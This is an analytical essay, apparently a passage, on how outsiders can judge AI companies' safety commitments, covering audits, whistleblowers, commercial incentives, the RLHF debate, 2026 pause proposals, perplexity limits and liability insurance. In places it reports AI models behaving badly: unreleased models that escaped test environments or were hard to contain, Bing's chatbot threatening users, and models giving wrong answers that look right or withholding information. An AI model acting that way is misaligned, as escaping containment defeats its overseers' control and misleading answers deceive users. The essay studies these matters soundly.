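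An annual audit is frequent enough to check who can stop a release, but not to check a model that the company updates every month. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and want them to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States created for accounting firms after the Enron scandal. OpenAI has backed two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Its support may be sincere, but the company will also want standards that suit it.

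### What employees are free to say

Employees can report things that a company would not show an auditor, but they may risk their jobs or money. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign even though he believed he would lose most of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, OpenAI apologised, released former employees from the agreements and promised not to take back their shares.

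Former employees who signed non-disparagement agreements have promised not to criticize the company, so their silence is almost no evidence that its safety work is good. Before taking a person's silence as a good sign, it helps to find out what they would lose by speaking.

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. In an open letter in June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that this leaves a gap, because many of the dangers that worried them weren't illegal. California's SB 53 partly closes the gap by protecting staff who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the protection covers only employees whose work involves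 assessing or managing such risks, and only when they tell the authorities or certain people inside the company, not when they talk to a journalist.

For its index, the Future of Life Institute examines whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. In March 2025, for example, an arbitrator granted Meta's request to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting her critical memoir. The institute found no clear whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai.

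### What staff accounts can show

Five days before Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, Robbie Miller, a manager in the company's driverless unit, emailed executives and lawyers. "The cars are routinely in accidents resulting in damage," he wrote, and he blamed poor behaviour by the operators or the technology. The Information published the email that December. The email is nearly ideal evidence because Miller was in a position to know about the events he described, Uber's own records could have proved him wrong, and he had no lawsuit or book to promote. A way to report concerns outside the company might have brought his warning to a regulator, though five days would have left little time to act.

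Jan Leike's statement that his team had struggled for compute is also first-hand evidence. Staff are much less reliable about what a future model will do, because they can't observe it yet. Their judgement still has some value, since they have used models that nobody outside the company has seen.

An Axios report from November 24, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report also said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

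The word "many" is hard to interpret. If a company had 5,000 employees and 5% of them held this view, a reporter could find 250 people to say so, even though the other 95% might disagree. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. A warning that a model is frighteningly powerful can also serve as advertising, but that explanation is less likely here because these employees were arguing against selling the models.

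The companies' replies make the report more credible. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Six days later, Anthropic announced its delay of at least six weeks. The replies and the delay suggest that the doubts extended beyond a few unhappy employees, though they don't show outsiders how dangerous the models are.

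The claim about containment is the one most worth following up, because the companies should have relevant records. METR's staff at Anthropic could ask how many times a model got around its restrictions, in how many tests, and what happened next. An OpenAI employee who wanted to direct Apollo to those records would first need to be on the approved list. Otherwise, Apollo would have to involve the company before continuing the conversation.

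## Whether the commercial reasons for safety work will last

Auditors and employees can tell outsiders what safety work a company is doing now, but whether the company will still be doing it in five years depends partly on its reasons. If the company does the work because it is profitable, a change in competition or technology could end the work without anyone at the company becoming less honest.

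### The company's share of the harm

Suppose a safety measure costs c and would avoid harm worth H. The company would bear only a share of that harm, s, through lawsuits, lost customers or lost permits. If it cares only about money, it funds the measure when

s × H > c

Society gains whenever a safety measure avoids more harm than it costs. A $20 million measure that avoids $100 million of harm is therefore worth having, but the company funds it only if it would bear more than 20% of that harm itself. A company that would bear half the harm saves $50 million and goes ahead, while one that would bear a tenth saves $10 million and drops the measure.

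Delay and limited assets can shrink the company's share further, as these invented cases show.

| Situation | Harm avoided | Loss the company avoids | Cost of the measure | Does the company fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It bears half the harm | $100 million | $50 million | $20 million | Yes |
| It bears a tenth | $100 million | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| It bears all the harm, but in 20 years | $100 million | $15 million | $20 million | No |
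| There is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the company has $100 billion to lose | $1 billion on average | $100 million on average | $150 million | No |

In the third case, a company that wants a 10% annual return treats $100 million in 20 years as worth about $15 million today (100 ÷ 1.1²⁰). In the last case, the company would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the damage, so it ignores the other nine-tenths. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

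Car crashes are close to the first case. They usually happen in public, the police record who was involved, and insurers have more than a century of claims to work from. The company's share can exceed 100%. Cruise, for example, lost its driverless permits and eventually its parent company's funding after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian.

A driverless-car company bears a smaller share of the harm its cars cause when they don't hit anything. In the US 101 crash, for example, a court might have put most of the blame on the driver who tried to get around the stopped Waymo. The formula predicts that companies will work harder on avoiding collisions than on choosing where to stop. That fits Understanding AI's finding that bad stops accounted for most of Waymo's possible mistakes, although choosing where to stop may simply be a harder problem.

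Much of the harm that frontier AI companies warn about resembles the last three cases. A victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. A model's effect on politics or jobs could be spread over millions of people, none of whom loses enough to sue. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was unusual because it had an identifiable victim and a known source, and California sued within four months.

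In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of accidents. A company whose product hurts its buyers risks losing sales as well as being sued. When a catastrophe would hurt other people, markets put too little pressure on the company to prevent it. Even the damage to the company's reputation would fall partly on its rivals, because an AI accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would make the public distrust the whole industry.

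AI companies also employ people who care about more than money, and their executives have a strong personal reason for caution, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. That reason is weaker if they expect a rival to build the same system anyway, because holding back would then lose them business without making them much safer.

### Russell's argument about household robots

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more optimistic about commercial incentives. He argues that companies will have strong economic reasons to work on the problem of human values long before any machine is smarter than people, because household robots and driverless cars have to operate among people who can't list everything they care about.

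In his best-known example, a robot has to make dinner, finds no meat in the house and cooks the family cat. The Future of Life Institute also tells the story and explains that the robot has no information about the cat's sentimental value. After one such headline, few people would want a robot from any manufacturer, so the industry needs a solution before it can sell many robots. In terms of the formula, the harm is obvious, the customer is the victim, and the company could lose its whole market.

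Russell expects the usual approach, giving a machine a fixed objective, to become less and less workable in the real world. He would instead make the machine uncertain about what people want. This would lead it to ask questions and act cautiously when it is unsure, which customers would also want. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes human-robot interaction research in which self-driving cars learned to back up slightly at four-way stops to signal human drivers to go first.

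The main reply is that a company needs only a solution good enough to sell its current product. Suppose a manufacturer would lose $100 million because its robots misunderstand their owners. A list of forbidden actions, such as cooking pets, costs $5 million and prevents 90% of the losses. A general solution costs $200 million and prevents all of them. The general solution would save only another $10 million on today's robots, so the manufacturer stops at the list. It would have even less reason to pay for the general solution if rivals could copy it.

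A list like that works because owners notice when something goes wrong and can switch the robot off. It may not work for a system that can do things nobody thought to forbid, or whose mistakes people can't recognise. Russell himself has written, in an essay for BBVA OpenMind, of "relentless scientific and economic pressure to build ever-more-capable systems". That pressure could lead companies to build systems on which their earlier fixes no longer work.

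Russell's argument therefore gives good reason to expect safety work on failures that customers can see. It gives much less reason to expect work on failures that would appear only in later systems, and frontier AI companies use those later failures to justify their research.

### The dispute over training from human feedback

The best real test of Russell's argument so far is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that researchers developed for alignment and companies then used to make chatbots worth paying for. It has three steps:

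1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The first model practises producing answers that get high scores.

In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. The method can teach a model things that nobody can write down as a rule, such as what makes a summary helpful. But the score measures what people like, so a wrong answer that looks right can score higher than a correct one.

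Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. He defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT made the method famous. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have implemented the basic solutions and seen how they fail. He also argued that more ambitious methods use many of the same parts, especially learning a reward from an expensive human supervisor.

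Christiano's critics objected that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. He replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, that simpler methods worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would have developed it once it became valuable. He guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, largely by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because of its convenient chat interface and earlier improvements in the underlying model.

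The closest thing to a controlled comparison was between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained the first to imitate highly rated answers and the second with RLHF. Christiano thought the second was only modestly better, though other commenters pointed out that their training data might also have differed. Habryka found better evidence for his view in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was commercially unusable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly.

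Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his figure of $10 billion meant an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted this as plausible and thought it might bring advanced AI forward by a week or two. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks because he expected more of the money to go to companies trying to build very advanced systems.

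A different commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it had done harm. Christiano answered that most research has an effect by making something happen sooner. This is a good answer, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. The value of the work depends on whether alignment researchers used the extra time to work on problems that RLHF doesn't solve.

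RLHF supports part of Russell's argument. Companies paid for alignment research on a large scale once it improved their products, and few of them are likely to stop using methods that customers value. To include this reason for safety work, the formula needs another term, b, for the extra revenue the measure brings in:

s × H + b > c

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was so useful commercially that a company would have funded it for that reason alone. A company's spending on RLHF is therefore very weak evidence that it will fund safety work that has no effect on sales. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, warned against assuming that progress on it is automatically progress on alignment. He wanted more work on training models to answer correctly when people can't easily judge the result, and on cases where a model has information that it leaves out of its answers to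 users. A company's spending on problems like these is better evidence of whether its safety work will last.

### Whether safety research requires building frontier models

Frontier AI companies have another argument for linking safety work to commerce. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how these problems and methods change as models grow. It also wanted to be able to provide convincing evidence if large models proved very dangerous. Such models are expensive, so a safety-focused organisation needs a great deal of money, and Anthropic raises part of it by selling access to its models.

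OpenAI's reasoning is similar. Its Charter states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating for safety would not be enough. *How we think about safety and alignment* says that OpenAI learns about safety by releasing systems in stages, and that it can't predict every problem from theory.

Opponents such as Habryka reply that another company at the frontier mostly adds a competitor to the race, and that outsiders have to trust its leaders to behave better than the rest. Anthropic acknowledged in *Core Views* that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but thought it would be worse if the most careful researchers could study only outdated models.

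The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. One is that safety researchers need to study very capable models, and Christiano's experience supports it. His team tried RLHF on an older kind of language model in 2017, and the results weren't promising enough to continue. He later expected more advanced methods, such as having models debate each other, to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about 100 times larger. Outsiders could test the claim further by listing the safety methods a company uses today and finding the smallest model on which each one worked. If most of them first worked on small models, the claim would look weaker.

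The other claim is that a safety-focused company has to build the frontier models itself. Christiano's experience doesn't support this, since a researcher could wait for someone else to build a larger model. He even thought that the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was their involvement in training language models, rather than their work on RLHF. Several kinds of evidence would help to test this claim:

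- If evaluators from METR or Apollo find important problems in models that they didn't build, then access may be enough. If they keep missing problems that the company's own researchers find, the claim looks stronger.
- If researchers can reproduce most of a company's safety findings on models that anyone can download, the company didn't need to be at the frontier to make them.
- If rivals bring their releases forward whenever a safety-focused company releases a better model, its presence is speeding up the race.
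- If the company uses a lead over its rivals to slow down and do more safety work, it is doing what the argument promised.

According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic published figures in December 2026 on three unreleased models from August, September and November, the last of which scored well above its best public model. Anthropic's researchers can therefore study models that most outsiders can't, as intended in *Core Views*. But the company can also use them to build its next models. To judge which use matters more, outsiders would need to know how much of each model's working time went to safety research.

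The same report quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. If a rented chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $140 million. This excludes staff, failed experiments and know-how, which probably cost far more. Still, a government could afford the computing for a single run, so the expense alone doesn't prove that only a company with products to sell can do this research.

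### What the companies did in 2026

By mid-2026, the leading companies had weakened their promises to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported an option to pause only if their rivals did too. An example with two companies and invented numbers shows why a sincere company might take this position. If both pause, each loses $1 billion in business but avoids harm that would have cost it $2 billion. A company that pauses alone loses $3 billion in business and avoids only $0.5 billion in harm, because the other company keeps taking most of the same risks.

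pausing alone: 0.5 − 3 = −$2.5 billion

pausing together: 2 − 1 = +$1 billion

A company in this position would want a joint pause but refuse to pause alone. A company that never wants to pause can also promise to pause if its rivals do, confident that they won't agree. Outsiders can tell the two apart only by what each does to bring about an agreement.

OpenAI's record on this is mixed. In July, Altman proposed an international body that could guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary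 pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the critics quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (2026), praised some of OpenAI's policy ideas, including those on auditing and incident reporting. But he noted that OpenAI executives had also led lobbying through Leading the Future, a political group that favours industry-friendly rules. One would expect a company that wanted binding limits to support politicians who might pass them.

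OpenAI stopped some work without waiting for anyone else. In August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September after another escape. These pauses fit the formula, because an incident that can bring lawsuits and subpoenas raises the company's own share of the harm. OpenAI described the September pause as having "a real competitive cost". The pause may have set the company back less than that suggests, since it was already so short of computing power that month that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced in November, is harder to explain by a particular incident.

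The proposals for limits on capability began on November 22, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's models predict text. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity, which comes from the probability a model gives to each word (or part of a word) that actually comes next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next word)

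perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right word a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. If it improves to 50%, its perplexity falls to 2. Companies would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that every frontier AI company accept "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed people, and show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it and give up human control. They also credited competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so they were asking for limits on a race that they partly defend.

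Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, reads this as saying "there are no limits". That is fair, because OpenAI could keep every promise in the text without changing its plans for the next model.

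The data are better evidence of good faith. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's acknowledgment that publishing the data "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Less than two weeks later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published its figures in return. One company's disclosure had led its rival to disclose too, at least when it had little to lose.

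Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offered to work on shared measures but argued that perplexity would make a poor limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures a model after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable by spending more on reinforcement learning.

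These objections seem right, though each company would also benefit from a measure that stopped its rivals first. Two companies' perplexity figures are comparable only if they test their models on the same text and divide it into words the same way. An agreed test run by an outside body would solve that problem. A company that accepted such a test and a specific first limit would give up far more than either company had given up by early December.

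### Liability and insurance

Governments can make the commercial reasons for safety work last longer by raising the share of the harm that a developer bears. If a court or legislature raises that share from a tenth to a half, the $20 million measure described at the start becomes worth funding, even if the company is no more public-spirited than before.

Lawsuits give companies a commercial reason for safety work only when victims can prove who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. Trout favours combining insurance with two legal rules used for nuclear power. Under no-fault liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless, so victims don't have to investigate how it made its decisions. Under exclusive liability, one company is responsible for the whole accident and can't pass the blame to its suppliers or customers.

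Insurance can weaken the incentive again. Suppose a company bears half of the $100 million harm and buys full insurance at a fixed price. The safety measure no longer saves it money, so it drops the measure. Economists call this moral hazard. But the insurer would save $50 million in claims if the company adopted the measure, so it could offer a $30 million discount for doing so. After paying $20 million for the measure, the company would be $10 million better off, and the insurer would be $20 million better off. Insurers can also inspect their customers, refuse to cover careless ones, and fund safety research that benefits everyone they insure.

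Insurers have often failed to do these things. Critics of the idea have documented insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information to avoid liability. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, accepts that insurance reduces harm only under certain conditions, and doesn't expect them to arise without government action. He would require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. He would also bar them from relying on an insurer owned by a single developer, because that developer would still bear the risk.

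A mutual would give AI companies a reason to check on each other, because each would help to pay for the others' disasters. It would also give the judgment-proof company in the table a reason to fund the $150 million measure, provided that the mutual passed on its savings. If that company had $100 billion of cover as well as its own $100 billion, the 1-in-1,000 disaster would cost it and the mutual $200 million on average, which is more than the measure costs.

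The remaining $800 billion of harm would still fall on other people, and no policy can pay out after a disaster that kills everyone. Insurers also have no past claims to help them estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Governments would still need to set rules in advance for the largest risks, but insurers' prices could be useful evidence for smaller ones. If an insurer published its discount for each safety measure, outsiders would know what the measure was worth to someone who loses money when it fails.
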